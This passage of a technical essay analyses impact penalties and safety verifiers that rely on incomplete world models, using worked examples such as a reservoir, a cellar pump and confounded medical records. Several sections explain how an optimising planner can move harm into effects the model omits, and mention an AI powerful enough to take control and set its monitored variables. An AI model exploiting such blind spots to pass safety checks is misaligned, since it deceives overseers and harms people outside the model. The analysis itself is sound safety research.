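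*Towards Safe World Models*, the survey by Xiaoma Wang and colleagues, gives another reason to expect omissions of this kind, because it describes learned world models that retain only what is useful for planning towards a task. One example is MuZero, a game-playing program whose model predicts rewards and values without reproducing the program's observations. Such a model may represent two situations identically because they lead to the same reward, even though they differ in a way that matters for safety. In Sushi, the agent gets its reward for reaching a goal square, and the diner has no influence on that reward. Nothing in training a model to predict it would require the model to represent the diner.

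### Effects that come back

The stepwise baseline discards both its errors and real effects after one step. Because it discards errors so quickly, it has so far looked like the safer choice when the model is incomplete. Losing real effects matters most when an effect spreads from the modelled variables to something the model omits, and later changes the modelled variables again.

Physicists have a standard way to describe what happens when someone tracks only part of a system, called the Mori–Zwanzig formalism. *Model Reduction with Memory and the Machine Learning of Dynamical Systems* (2018) introduces it with one tracked and one untracked variable, in continuous time. In daily steps, with no action by the system, the example reads

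$$x_{t+1} = a\,x_t + b\,u_t, \qquad u_{t+1} = c\,x_t + d\,u_t.$$

Solving the second equation for $u_t$ and putting the result into the first gives

$$x_{t+1} = \underbrace{a\,x_t}_{\text{present}} + \underbrace{b\sum_{k=0}^{t-1} d^k c\, x_{t-1-k}}_{\text{memory}} + \underbrace{b\,d^t u_0}_{\text{unknown start}}.$$

The memory term contains all the past effects of $x$ on $u$ that now affect $x$ in turn. The last term, which the literature calls noise, comes from the initial state of $u$. A change in $x$ today affects $u$ tomorrow through $c$. That effect fades or persists in $u$ according to $d$, and it feeds back into $x$ through $b$.

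*Partial Observation of Linear Systems with the Mori-Zwanzig Formalism* (2026) derives closed formulas for these terms in larger linear systems. Nonlinear systems can have the same problem. *Delay-coordinate reconstruction and conditional-moment causal diagnostics in stochastic systems* (2026) explains that when only some variables are observed, their present values are generally not enough to predict their next ones. *Renormalized Reduced Order Models with Memory for Long Time Prediction* (2017) concludes that anyone building a reduced model must either approximate the memory term or argue convincingly that it is negligible. The partial world model used here, $\hat{x}_{t+1} = f(\hat{x}_t, a_t)$, has no memory term.

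The reservoir makes the consequence concrete. Suppose that the 3 units released on day 3 flood some fields downstream, and that the farmers respond by diverting the stream from day 6 onward. The reservoir then loses 1 unit a day and stands at 89 on day 10. Without the system it would have stood at 94, so the true effect is 5, made up of the 3 units released and 2 units that the stream no longer brings. The penalties depend on what the simulation includes:

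| Simulation includes | Inaction penalty on day 10 | Stepwise penalty on days 6 to 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Stream and farmers | 5 | 0 |
| Stream only | 5 | 0.4 a day |
| Neither | 1 | 0 |

If the simulation includes everything, the stepwise baseline includes the farmers' whole response, so the system isn't penalized for it. By day 6 the farmers have decided to divert the stream, and they would do so whether or not the system acted that day. Inaction rollouts could have added the lost water to the penalty on day 3, but only with a model that predicts how farmers respond to flooding.

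If the simulation includes the stream but not the farmers, the lost water appears as an unexplained difference of 0.4 units a day. This equals the false penalty for doing nothing in the first version of the example, where the model omitted the stream. An engineer might reasonably decide that the model's figure for the stream was out of date and set it to zero. The penalty would then disappear because the stepwise baseline would include the effect.

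If the simulation includes neither, the system perversely ends up with a lower total penalty for provoking the farmers than for doing nothing. Before day 6 it incurs a penalty of 0.4 on a day without releases, because the stream keeps the water higher than the model predicts. Once the farmers have diverted the stream, the real reservoir behaves exactly as the model predicts and the penalty stops. By day 10 the total penalty is 4.2, only slightly more than the 4 for doing nothing, and from then on the system avoids 0.4 every day.

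The inaction baseline registers the full effect of 5 as long as the model includes the stream, but it can't show what caused the difference between the observed and simulated levels. Suppose the farmers did nothing and the stream dried up by itself on day 6. The reservoir would again stand at 89 and the simulation would again give 94, so the penalty would still be 5. But the stream would also have dried up without the system, so the true no-action level would be 92 and the true effect only 3.

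In the equation for $x$, the system's returning influence and the unrelated behaviour of $u$ both enter through the coupling $b$, so a sensor on $x$ records only their sum. Disturbance observers have the same ambiguity. *Disturbance Observer-based Robust Control and Its Applications* (2019) defines the quantity that an observer estimates as a sum of external disturbances, unknown dynamics of the machine and errors in the model's parameters. A controller can cancel this sum without separating its parts, but an impact penalty has to separate them to penalise a system for its own effects.

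In *Look Back*, Kim, Abbasov and colleagues (2026) separate some of them by training models to edit what really happened. These models predict how an observed course of events would have differed under another action and the same luck. A standard world model instead generates a new future for the alternative action, which mixes the action's effect with chance events and the model's own errors. Kim, Abbasov and colleagues prove that the edited result can be exact even if the underlying model has the wrong probabilities for chance events, because the error cancels when the model first infers the luck from the observation and then reuses it.

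The test used the dinosaur game in the Chrome browser, where obstacles appear regardless of what the player does. An edited future should therefore contain the same obstacles as the real one. The pixel error in the obstacles was 2.34 for the editing model and 9.57 for the standard model.

In the reservoir, editing solves the first problem. On day 3 the water falls by 3.6 units, of which the system released 3. The remaining fall is 0.6, where the model predicts 1. The edited no-action world keeps the unexplained 0.4 units, so its level on day 10 is 94 and a single release of 3 units incurs a penalty of exactly 3. But Kim and colleagues assume that luck is independent of the agent's actions, which is true of the obstacles in the game but not of the farmers' response. From day 6 the observed inflow is zero, and the edited no-action world copies that zero as if a dry spell had caused it. The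 baseline on day 10 drops to 92, so the penalty omits the two units that the farmers withheld because of the flood.

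## What goes wrong when both trajectories are simulated?

Before deployment, a verifier has no real outcomes to measure, so it computes the penalty from two runs of the same model, one with the system's planned actions and one with only no-ops. For the reservoir whose model omits a stream, this works much better than comparing the observed water level with a simulated one. But some effects are missing from both runs, and the model gets the size of others wrong.

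### Why shared errors cancel

As before, $x_t$ and $x'_t$ are the true levels with and without the system, and the hats mark simulated values. The simulated difference is

$$\hat{x}_t - \hat{x}'_t = \underbrace{(x_t - x'_t)}_{\text{true effect}} + \underbrace{(\hat{x}_t - x_t) - (\hat{x}'_t - x'_t)}_{\text{difference between the two errors}}.$$

If the model is wrong by the same amount in both runs, the errors cancel, however large they are. In the reservoir, the model omits an inflow of 0.4 units a day and the system releases 3 units on day 3. The levels on day 10 are then:

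| | With the release | Without it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality | 91 | 94 | 3 |
| Model | 87 | 90 | 3 |

Both simulated levels are 4 units too low, so the error cancels and the verifier still gets the correct difference of 3, whereas comparing the observed 91 with the simulated 90 gave 1. A misread starting level also cancels here, because both runs start from the same wrong figure.

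Doing nothing now incurs no penalty, whatever the model omits, because the two runs are identical. This removes the incentive to interfere. In Sushi, when the model omits the diner, the agent no longer gains by taking the dish off the belt. But it doesn't lose anything either, because the dish stays intact in both runs, so the penalty doesn't protect the diner's meal.

*Counterfactual Quotient Models* (Chen, Wang and Li, 2026) proves a general version of the cancellation. It writes each simulated outcome as a part that all actions share plus a part that depends on the action. Subtracting the average over actions removes the shared part exactly, even if it is large and unpredictable. If the runs share it only approximately, the mismatch remains, so chance events must be the same in both runs. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) makes the same point about hidden background factors: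 two futures can each look plausible and still be useless as a comparison, for instance if it rains in only one.

Climate scientists also subtract one model run from another. According to *Climate Change*, an Iowa State University course page, subtracting a simulation of the present climate from one with doubled carbon dioxide "reduces, if not eliminates" the model's bias. This assumes that the bias is similar in both climates, which may not be true. In *Errors in climate model daily precipitation and temperature output*, Maurer, Das and Cayan (2013) found that biases differed between average and extreme values, and between one set of historical years and another.

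A learned model may also make different errors in the two trajectories. Chen and colleagues tested this on four simulated machines, with a large random process that no action could affect mixed into the observations. They trained an ordinary world model to predict whole futures, then subtracted its predictions for different actions. They scored the result by its squared error relative to the size of the true effects, so a model that always predicts "no effect" scores 1. The world model did worse than this on all four machines, scoring between 1.02 and 1.65. A network of the same design, trained directly on differences between paired runs, scored 0.000007 on the simplest machine, a pole on a cart, but it also did worse than predicting no effect on a walking robot.

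A small error in predicted states also does not guarantee a small error in predicted effects. In *Does Your World Model Know Actions Have Consequences?*, Gaggar, Berry and Murphey (2026) retrained one part of a robot's world model separately on three datasets: a uniform sweep of the workspace, expert demonstrations, and expert demonstrations with random noise added to the actions. The version trained on the sweep was the worst at predicting both states and effects. The two versions trained on demonstrations predicted states about equally well, but the one trained with noise was about 16% better at predicting the effect of a changed action in a cube-pushing task and about 48% better in a peg-insertion task.

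### A threshold the model puts in the wrong place

The stream cancelled out completely because the reservoir model is linear. In a linear system, hydrologists can solve separate problems and add the solutions, which they call superposition (US Geological Survey, *The principle of superposition and its application in ground-water hydraulics*, 1984). They can therefore calculate the contributions of the stream and the release independently.

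This rule fails when the harm depends on a threshold. Suppose the model also includes a fish pond beside the reservoir, which dries out if the level drops below 92. In reality, the level on day 10 is 94 without the release and 91 with it, so the release dries out the pond. The model predicts levels of 90 and 87, so the pond dries out in both runs and the verifier finds that the release did it no harm. If the threshold were 88, the verifier would make the opposite mistake and find that the release dries out the pond, when in reality the pond survives.

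Omitting the stream from the model hides the damage, because it puts both simulated pond levels on the wrong side of the threshold. This happens even though the system has no influence on the stream and the model includes the pond.

### Effects that neither run contains

The two-variable system from the previous section shows which omissions matter when everything is linear. Write $\Delta x_t$ and $\Delta u_t$ for the true differences that the system has made to the modelled and the omitted variable. After the system has acted,

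$$\Delta x_{t+1} = a\,\Delta x_t + b\,\Delta u_t, \qquad \Delta u_{t+1} = c\,\Delta x_t + d\,\Delta u_t.$$

If $c = 0$ and the system doesn't act on $u$ directly, as with the stream, $\Delta u$ stays at zero. A model with the right value of $a$ then gives the right effect on $x$, however $u$ changes on its own.

Now suppose that the release floods a field downstream. The reservoir affects the field, so $c$ is not zero, but the field does not affect the reservoir, so $b = 0$. The model can then predict the reservoir perfectly while giving no information about the field. If the safety clause allows a deviation of up to 3, the verifier correctly proves that the plan satisfies it even though the plan floods the field, and the proof would be the same if the plan flooded a village.

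Comparing the observed level with a simulated one also misses the field, but it can detect effects that later feed back into the level. When the flooded farmers diverted the stream, for example, the inaction baseline could capture the full effect of 5 units. Comparing two simulations that omit the farmers still gives 3, because neither run contains anyone who is flooded and diverts the stream.

Even if the model includes the field, it will miss the outlet's effect on it if the link between them is missing. *WhatIf* (Yang, Sun and Zhao, 2026) describes a world model for robot arms that draws a graph of which objects influence which others under each action. If an object has no incoming link under either of two actions, the model sets the difference between the two outcomes for that object to exactly zero. This is sensible for a block at the far end of the table, because it keeps small prediction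 errors from being mistaken for effects of the arm. But the difference is also set to zero when something does influence the object and the graph omits the link.

A world model tends to leave out whatever is irrelevant to the assigned task, and that is mostly what an impact penalty is supposed to protect. *Mitigating Negative Side Effects via Environment Shaping* (2021) points out that designers usually check that a model contains what the task requires. In its example, a robot dirties a rug by pushing a box over it, because dirt on rugs was irrelevant to the task and so was left out of the model. Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar (2020), in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*, consider some incompleteness inevitable in any complex real setting.

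### When the omitted part pushes back

If neither $b$ nor $c$ is zero, the model also gets the effect on its own variable wrong. Suppose that the inflow depends on the water level, and that for every unit the reservoir is lower, an extra 0.1 units flow in each day. The reservoir then regains 10% of the gap between the two true levels every day. Seven days after the release the effect is

$$3 \times 0.9^7 \approx 1.4.$$

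Or suppose that the inflow falls by 0.1 units for every unit the reservoir is lower, perhaps because people upstream hold back water when they see the level dropping. The gap then grows by 10% a day, and the effect on day 10 is

$$3 \times 1.1^7 \approx 5.8.$$

The model has no such response, so its gap never changes:

| Response of the inflow | True effect, day 10 | True effect, day 30 | Model, any day from day 3 |
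|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Restores 10% of the gap daily | 1.4 | 0.2 | 3 |
| Widens the gap by 10% daily | 5.8 | 39 | 3 |

A clause that allows a deviation of 4 would permit the release in all three cases, including the one in which releasing 3 units eventually causes the reservoir to lose 39.

In the restoring case, the model overstates the effect on the reservoir, but it can miss losses elsewhere, because the water that refills the reservoir has to come from somewhere. For example, when people pump water out of an aquifer, more water flows in and less flows out, which is called "streamflow depletion" or "capture" (USGS, 2012). The aquifer recovers partly with water that rivers and springs lose. In some parts of the United States, groundwater supplies as much as 90% of annual streamflow. If the gap in the reservoir shrinks from 3 units to 1.4, something outside the model may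 have lost the other 1.6.

An older USGS paper shows how much a well's effects can depend on its surroundings. If an aquifer has been too full to absorb all the water that reaches it, pumping makes room and may draw more water in. But pumping can't increase the natural recharge of an aquifer that was already absorbing everything that reached it. Two wells with identical pumps can therefore have different long-term effects, and a model containing only the wells would predict the same effects for both.

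### Why optimisation makes the invisible effects worse

So far the plans were fixed in advance. A planner that searches for the best score compares many plans, so the penalty affects which kinds of harm it ends up choosing.

Suppose the system has to deliver 3 units of water to a town, which it can take from the reservoir or pump from wells. The model includes the reservoir's level and the amount delivered, but not the groundwater or the streams it feeds.

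| Plan | Water delivered | Deviation in the model | Effect outside the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take it from the reservoir | 3 | 3 | none |
| Pump it from the wells | 3 | 0 | streams lose water |

Without a penalty, the two plans score the same. With any positive penalty weight $\beta$, the planner pumps from the wells. It would do so even if the wells cost more to run, as long as the extra cost was less than the penalty avoided. A designer who raises $\beta$ to protect the environment therefore raises the extra cost the planner will accept to put the damage where the model doesn't count it. The planner needs no information about the streams to do this, because it chooses the wells for their better score.

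A fixed limit puts less pressure on the system than a penalty it can keep reducing. Dalrymple and colleagues want safety specifications to be possible to satisfy completely, so that there is nothing left to optimise once a plan has passed. If the clause allows a deviation of 3, both plans pass and the system has no reason to prefer the wells. But the pressure returns whenever the task needs more impact than the clause allows. If the town needs 4 units, taking them all from the reservoir violates the clause, while pumping them from the wells doesn't.

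Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) analyse a more extreme form of this in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, people care about several attributes of the world that compete for limited resources, and a robot maximises a score that includes only some of them. If the world settles into a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its lowest possible value. Otherwise, the robot could lower an omitted attribute a little, use the freed resources to raise an included one, and get a higher score, so the state would not be final.

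The result depends on resources competing with each other and on the robot optimising without limit. A system that makes one delivery of water won't drive every stream to its minimum. But where an omitted resource can replace a modelled one, the system still has an incentive to use the omitted one.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also consider having the robot keep constant every attribute its score leaves out. If the score values the remaining attributes as people do, any gain in the score is then a real gain. They describe impact penalties as early attempts at this, and warn that it is hard to require a robot to leave alone a large and unknown set of attributes. Designers add an impact penalty to protect what the task reward leaves out, but if the world model is incomplete, the penalty is incomplete too, because it can cover only what the model contains.

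Even without deliberate substitution, searching through many plans favours those the model gets wrong. In their survey, Xiaoma Wang and colleagues note that optimisation can favour actions whose outcomes a model predicts too optimistically, which for an impact penalty means predicting too little impact. A model could therefore be accurate for a typical plan and still be badly wrong about the one the search selects.

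### Rollouts that start from an observed state

During operation, the stepwise baseline can start from the latest measurement, which is an advantage over the verifier. With inaction rollouts, though, everything after that measurement is simulated.

The penalty depends on where the two simulations separate. If one starts from today's measured level and the other from a prediction based on yesterday's, the comparison includes the stream's 0.4 units, and the system is again penalized for doing nothing. If both start from the same measured level, the stream's effect cancels out. Tong and colleagues' formula starts both from the same measured level, so doing nothing incurs no penalty even if the model is wrong.

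The fresh measurement does help, and it would put the fish pond on the correct side of its threshold today. But it doesn't tell the model what the inflow will do next. For the release of 3 units, the discounted rollout formula with $\gamma = 0.99$ gives 3 in the model. If the inflow restores 10% of the gap daily, the true value is

$$3 \cdot \frac{1-\gamma}{1-0.9\,\gamma} \approx 0.28,$$

and if the gap grows by 10% daily, the sum has no finite value at all.

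Later measurements don't correct the mistake. The stepwise baseline penalizes the release only on day 3, using that day's forecast. If the reservoir is much lower by day 10 than predicted, both new simulations start from the lower level, so comparing them doesn't capture the unexpected drop.

A proof made before deployment can't even start from a freshly observed state. The verifier must either simulate the starting states too or prove the clause for every state the system might reach, and that proof covers only states in the model.

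### How much confidence carries over to the real world?

By the bound of Dalrymple and colleagues, we can be at least $(1-\epsilon)^n$ confident in a proof over $n$ steps if the model goes wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$ at each step. With $\epsilon = 0.001$ and $n = 100$,

$$(1 - 0.001)^{100} \approx 0.905.$$

That is for one trajectory, but a low-impact clause is a claim about two, and the model has to be right about both. For each trajectory, the chance of an error is at most 0.095, so the chance of an error in at least one is at most 0.19. We can therefore be at least 0.8 confident that the model is right about both. This union bound holds even if the two errors are related, as they probably are when both runs use the same model. It weakens quickly as the number of steps grows, and from 693 steps on it guarantees nothing, although at that point the bound for a single trajectory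 is still close to one half.

The bound doesn't quite fit this problem, because it's unclear what counts as going wrong. If any incorrect number counts, the missing stream makes the model wrong every day, so $\epsilon = 1$ and the bound is zero, even though the verifier's answer of 3 was correct. If only errors about things in the specification count, $\epsilon$ can be tiny, but the field isn't in the specification and may still flood. So the bound is too pessimistic about errors that cancel and doesn't cover harms that the model omits.

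Engineers also have to estimate $\epsilon$. They can compare the forecast for the run with the system's actions to what happens after deployment, but they can never check the no-action forecast directly, because the system did act. Gaggar and colleagues measure how well a model predicts the effects of actions by resetting the environment to exactly the same state and trying a different action, which they acknowledge restricts their test to simulation.

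Yang and colleagues prove that ordinary records can't settle the matter, even in principle. In a coin-flip version of their example, a reservoir rises or falls by 1 unit each day with equal chance, whether or not the system opens a small valve. The valve might make no difference, or opening it might turn every rise into a fall and every fall into a rise. In both cases, half the days show a rise with the valve open or closed, so the records look alike. But on any given day the valve's effect is 0 in the first case and 2 units in the second. *Counterfactual World Models* (2026) likewise proves that a model trained only on what happened can't by itself determine what another action would have done in the same event.

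An impact clause could cover only averages, which are the same in both worlds. That would be a weaker guarantee, because the valve's average effect is zero even in the world where it reverses every day.

### Can a long list of monitored variables catch large effects?

The most natural defence is to choose variables that any large effect would disturb, instead of trying to cover everything. Armstrong and Levinstein's huge lists of assorted quantities (known as coarse-graining) are based on this idea, and some evidence supports it. In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020), agents had to preserve their ability to earn a single randomly generated reward. They avoided many side effects that the reward had not been designed to detect, which the paper calls rather surprising. A measure can therefore protect things its designer did not have in mind, as long as those things affect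 what it measures.

A rough calculation shows why the defence should work better for sweeping changes than for local ones. Suppose that the model is so poor that it misses 90% of the links between a plan and the listed variables. A plan that really affects 100 of them would escape notice entirely with probability

$$0.9^{100} \approx 0.00003,$$

if the omissions were independent. A plan that affects only one would escape nine times out of ten.

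The argument depends heavily on the assumption of independence. If the model leaves out groundwater, it also leaves out everything that groundwater affects, such as springs, wetlands and summer river flow. A hundred listed variables may then all fail for the same reason. A planner that searches for low penalties is also more likely than random selection to find plans that escape the penalty.

Chen and colleagues give a more formal test, although they designed it for rewards. Suppose a weighted sum of the monitored variables is within $\epsilon_r$ of the harm people care about in every possible situation. Then an action's effect on the weighted sum is within $2m\epsilon_r$ of its effect on the harm, where $m$ is the number of steps, or their total weight if later steps are discounted. If $\epsilon_r$ is small, the monitored variables are a good substitute for the harm.

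The test fails completely for the flooded field. Each day is scored 1 if the field is flooded and 0 if it isn't. If the monitored variables are unrelated to the field, the best estimate from them is one half every day, so $\epsilon_r = 0.5$. Over ten days the possible error is $2 \times 10 \times 0.5 = 10$, the difference between ten days of flooding and none.

The condition "in every possible situation" is also hard to meet, because a list that tracks harm under normal conditions may stop doing so once a system optimises against it. Dalrymple and colleagues raise this problem about using proxies for harm. In a footnote, Armstrong and Levinstein concede an extreme version, in which an AI is powerful enough to take control of the world and set the listed variables to any values it chooses. They intend the list to catch the AI before it gets that far.

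They also say that nobody needs to measure the variables precisely, because the AI only has to estimate how its plans would affect them. That makes the list easy to extend, but it also means that checking the list is another comparison between two predictions. Suppose the designer of the reservoir system adds a river gauge to the list. If the model connects the outlet to the river, the verifier will detect a large release. It will detect pumping from the wells only if the model also connects pumping to the river's flow. A real gauge could register the loss without that link, but only after the verifier has approved the plan and the system has been deployed.

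## Can data correct the simulated no-action trajectory?

Real measurements contain effects that a partial model omits, so it seems natural to use them to repair the no-action forecast. Whether this works depends on what the forecast is for. Yang and colleagues distinguish three questions by the circumstances they assume, such as friction, weather or luck:

- **Prediction:** what usually follows when the system does nothing? This assumes the circumstances in which somebody tends to choose inaction.
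- **Intervention:** what would follow if someone imposed inaction? This assumes any circumstances that fit what is known beforehand, including those in which everyone would normally act.
- **Counterfactual:** what would have followed in this very event? This assumes only circumstances that also fit the observed outcome.

Penalizing something the system has just done requires estimating what would have happened if it had not acted, which is the counterfactual question. A verifier is used before there is an outcome, so it requires an estimate of what would happen if the system were made to do nothing, which is the intervention question. Records of idle periods directly show only what happens when the system happens to be idle, which is the prediction question.

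For example, a model of a cellar with a pump might leave out the weather. Half of all nights are stormy, and the operators run the pump on 90% of stormy nights and 10% of calm ones. On stormy nights, the cellar floods with probability 0.8 if the pump is off and 0.2 if it is on. On calm nights, it never floods.

| | Flood, pump off | Flood, pump on | Apparent effect of pumping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction, from the records | 0.08 | 0.18 | +0.10 |
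| Intervention | 0.40 | 0.10 | −0.30 |

Only a tenth of the nights with the pump off are stormy, so the records show a flood on $0.1 \times 0.8 = 0.08$ of them. If the pump stayed off every night, the cellar would flood on $0.5 \times 0.8 = 0.40$ of nights. A model trained on the records would therefore predict that pumping causes floods, and a penalty based on it would discourage the system from pumping.

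### Why inaction looks harmless in the records

The weather influences both the operators' choice and the outcome, which statisticians call confounding. Operators mostly leave a system alone when that is safe, so taking no action looks safer in the records than it would be. More records of the same kind would make the estimate more precise but would not remove this bias.

In medicine, inaction can mean sending a patient home. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a 1990s project to identify pneumonia patients at low risk of dying who could be treated as outpatients. One program learned the rule that asthma lowers the risk. The pattern in the data was real, but it arose because doctors usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, which worked so well that these patients died less often than others. Without hospital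 care, their risk would have been much higher.

The project's neural networks were its most accurate models, but the team considered them too risky to use on real patients because nobody could inspect them for other such errors. Caruana and colleagues later found the asthma pattern again in records of 14,199 patients. Their newer method produces a separate curve for each risk factor, so an expert can delete or redraw the one for asthma. This repair works only if the expert already knows the curve is wrong. Caruana and colleagues suspected the same problem with chest pain and chronic lung disease but left both for further investigation.

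Newer methods haven't solved the problem. *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice* (Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues, 2025) reports that in pneumonia data from 1989, a history of asthma lowers the estimated odds of death by 20%. The choice of model or algorithm made little difference. In three decades of intensive-care records from one hospital system, the paper also found that patients with severely raised sodium had a lower estimated risk than patients at the upper edge of the healthy range, apparently because doctors treat severe cases aggressively. For creatinine, a sign of kidney trouble, the paradox grew stronger as treatment improved.

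Rezende, Danihelka and colleagues (2020), in *Causally Correct Partial Models for Reinforcement Learning*, showed that partial models are especially exposed to this bias. Any information that guides the choice of action but is missing from the model acts as a confounder. If $u$ is the omitted variable and $y$ the outcome, a model trained on records learns

$$p(y \mid a) = \sum_u p(u \mid a)\, p(y \mid u, a),$$

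but a forecast for an imposed action needs

$$p(y \mid do(a)) = \sum_u p(u)\, p(y \mid u, a).$$

The $do$ means that someone sets the action without regard to $u$. In the cellar example, $p(u \mid a)$ is 10%, the share of idle nights that are stormy, and $p(u)$ is 50%, the share of all nights that are stormy.

In the paper's example, an agent walks into a forest and meets a teddy bear or a grizzly with equal chance. Hugging the teddy earns 1, hugging the grizzly earns −0.5, and running away earns nothing, so hugging every bear earns 0.25 on average. But a sensible agent mostly hugs teddies, so a model that leaves out the type of bear learns that hugging is worth almost 1. If the agent can also stay at home for a reward of 0.6, it should, because even perfect behaviour in the forest earns only 0.5 on average. In the experiments, a planner using the confounded model kept choosing the forest.

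Rezende and colleagues also derived the models that would result from 500 randomly generated behaviours. The better the behaviour, the more unrealistically optimistic the confounded model became. Small formal models for safety proofs are probably especially prone to this confounding, because a capable controller with cameras and other sensors will usually respond to far more than the model contains.

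The model doesn't have to include the bears to avoid this bias. Rezende and colleagues record an intermediate step $z$ between what the agent perceives and what it does, such as the action it intended before a random device sometimes replaced it. The forecast then averages over intentions:

$$p(y \mid do(a)) = \sum_z p(z)\, p(y \mid z, a).$$

In the cellar example, suppose a device occasionally overrides the operators. On nights when they intend to leave the pump off and it stays off, the cellar floods with probability 0.08. On nights when they intend to run it but the device keeps it off, the probability is $0.9 \times 0.8 = 0.72$. The operators intend each on half of the nights, so the average is 0.40, which is the correct probability of a flood with the pump off, even though the model still contains no weather. But the 0.72 comes entirely from nights when the device stopped the operators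 from pumping.

Engineers can build such a record into an AI system because they control how it chooses actions. This is harder with people, who may act on things they never write down. Yang and colleagues mention other remedies, including logging everything the decision-maker saw and modelling the hidden influence explicitly.

### One event with two possible impacts

Even perfect data about imposed inaction can leave the counterfactual question open, as the reservoir valve example showed. *Counterfactual World Models*, from November 2026, illustrates this with a random number $U$, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, that represents the luck in one event. Acting always yields $U$. In one possible world, which we can call the matching world, inaction also yields $U$. In a mirrored world, inaction yields $1-U$.

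The outcomes of inaction have the same distribution in both worlds, so ordinary records look identical however many there are. Suppose the system acts and the outcome is 0.9. Inaction would have yielded 0.9 in the matching world, for an impact of 0, but 0.1 in the mirrored world, for an impact of 0.8. Penalizing the average size of the impact instead of its size in each event doesn't solve the problem, because that average is 0 in the matching world and 0.5 in the mirrored one.

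The general proof works in the same way. A model has a rule for each action that turns luck into an outcome. Relabelling the luck in one action's rule, for instance by swapping $U$ and $1-U$, leaves every forecast of observable outcomes unchanged as long as the luck keeps the same distribution. But it changes the answers to counterfactual questions, because answering them requires inferring the luck from the observed outcome and then applying another action's rule to it. Neither a larger model nor a perfect fit to the data can rule out such relabellings.

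Suppose the pump ran last night and the cellar floor stayed dry. We know every probability in the example, and we can work out that the probability that there was a storm is 0.88. But the chance that the cellar would have flooded without the pump could be anywhere between 0.66 and 0.88. It is 0.66 if running the pump never causes a flood, and 0.88 if every storm that floods the cellar with the pump on would have left it dry with the pump off. Someone who understands pumps would choose 0.66, but that knowledge comes from outside the records.

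### Reusing the part that the model failed to predict

*Counterfactual World Models* supplies outside knowledge of this sort for physical systems. Over a short time, an action and a hidden disturbance often push on a system separately, so their effects add up. If a boat ends up two metres east of where a model predicted, a current probably carried it there and would have carried it about as far on a slightly different heading. Write $\mu(x_t, a)$ for the model's average prediction. The corrected estimate for another action $a'$ is

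$$\hat{x}_{t+1}(a') = x_{t+1} + \mu(x_t, a') - \mu(x_t, a_t),$$

which is the observed outcome plus the model's predicted difference between the actions.

In the reservoir with the missing stream, the level is 98.8 before the system releases 3 units on day 3 and 95.2 afterwards. The model predicts 94.8 with the release and 97.8 without it. The corrected no-action level is $95.2 + 97.8 - 94.8 = 98.2$, which is exactly right because the stream adds the same 0.4 units whether or not the system releases water.

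The correction is exact, however large the disturbance, if the effects of actions and disturbances add exactly and the model correctly predicts the average effect of changing the action. No other rule is exact in every such world. If the effects do not add exactly but the model still predicts the average correctly, the mean squared error equals the variance of the action's effect across disturbances. For a smooth system and a step of duration $h$, the typical error is at most $2Ch^2$, where $C$ depends on the system. Halving the step cuts this bound to a quarter, and no method using the same kind of data can achieve a faster rate for all such systems.

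This doesn't tell an engineer how short the step has to be. Ordinary records can't settle that either, because they don't reveal how an action and a disturbance combine within one event. The correction also needs several other conditions, which the paper illustrates with examples:

| Condition | Holds, for example | Fails, for example |
|---|---|---|
| Actions in the records depend only on what the model sees and on independent chance | an autopilot using the same camera | a skipper who feels the current and steers against it |
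| The records cover the alternative action | random exploration of rudder positions | a question about a hard turn when the autopilot never made one |
| The disturbance adds its own force | a current on a boat | a worn motor that delivers part of the command |
| Nothing collides or reaches a limit during the step | an arm moving freely | a ball hitting a wall |
| The model's inputs determine how the system responds to the action | position, with earlier images to show speed | a hidden object |

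An impact penalty needs records of real inaction to meet the coverage condition. Any partial world model may not meet the condition on the model's inputs, because it may omit a variable that changes what the action does.

### How well the correction works

The experiments used simulated machines, and the models received only images of them. The simulator could replay an event with the same hidden disturbance and a different action, so the experimenters knew the true counterfactual. They used these replays only for scoring, and trained the models on ordinary records of about 8,000 episodes per environment.

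For a robot hand, a ball-in-cup toy, a robot arm and a liquid-carrying task, the uncorrected models explained 38–46% of the variance in the counterfactual outcomes. With the correction, the same models explained 86–96%. A forecaster with a perfect simulator but no knowledge of the observed outcome explained only about 50%, because the disturbances caused roughly half of the variance. Copying the observed outcome explained 7–44%, so the models' predicted differences mattered too. Reaching 90–94% for a simulated underwater vehicle took sixteen times as much data.

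The experimenters also looked for an action that would have reached a goal in the event that had just occurred. The corrected models found one in 35–69% of events, compared with 14–23% for a planner that had access to the simulator but not the outcome.

The gains are large, but the conditions were favourable. The experimenters drew the evaluated actions at random, independently of the disturbance, which ruled out the confounding that affects pump operators and doctors. Each result also covers only one step.

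The correction failed where the theory predicts it will. When a fault multiplied the robot hand's commands instead of adding to them, corrected forecasts explained at most 11% of the variance, while uncorrected ones explained 41–42%. In a task where a robot pushes a block, the hidden disturbance could determine whether the robot touched the block. Even with exact average predictions, the correction explained only 6% of the variance in one measure of the block's motion, and in two other measures it did worse than always guessing the average.

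The correction failed more gradually for a boat in a swirling current. It was nearly perfect when the eddies were a thousand boat lengths across. When the eddies were only about as wide as the distance the boat moved, the squared error rose to about half that of a perfect forecast made without seeing the outcome, because another heading would have taken the boat into a different current.

Faults that scale a command cause particular trouble for a no-action baseline. Suppose the reservoir's worn outlet lets out 6 units when the system orders a release of 3. The level then falls from 98.8 to 92.2, and the corrected no-action level is 95.2. The true no-action level is still 98.2, because a closed outlet releases nothing. The correction treats the 3 extra units as a loss that would have happened anyway, so the penalty counts only half of the impact.

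### Two other ways to connect the outcomes

Two papers from November 2026 also start from the observed event. Kim and colleagues train on pairs of simulated outcomes that share the same random draws, when such pairs are available. Otherwise, they use a diffusion model, which turns random noise into an image in many small steps. They run the model backwards from the observed image to recover the noise, then forwards with a different action.

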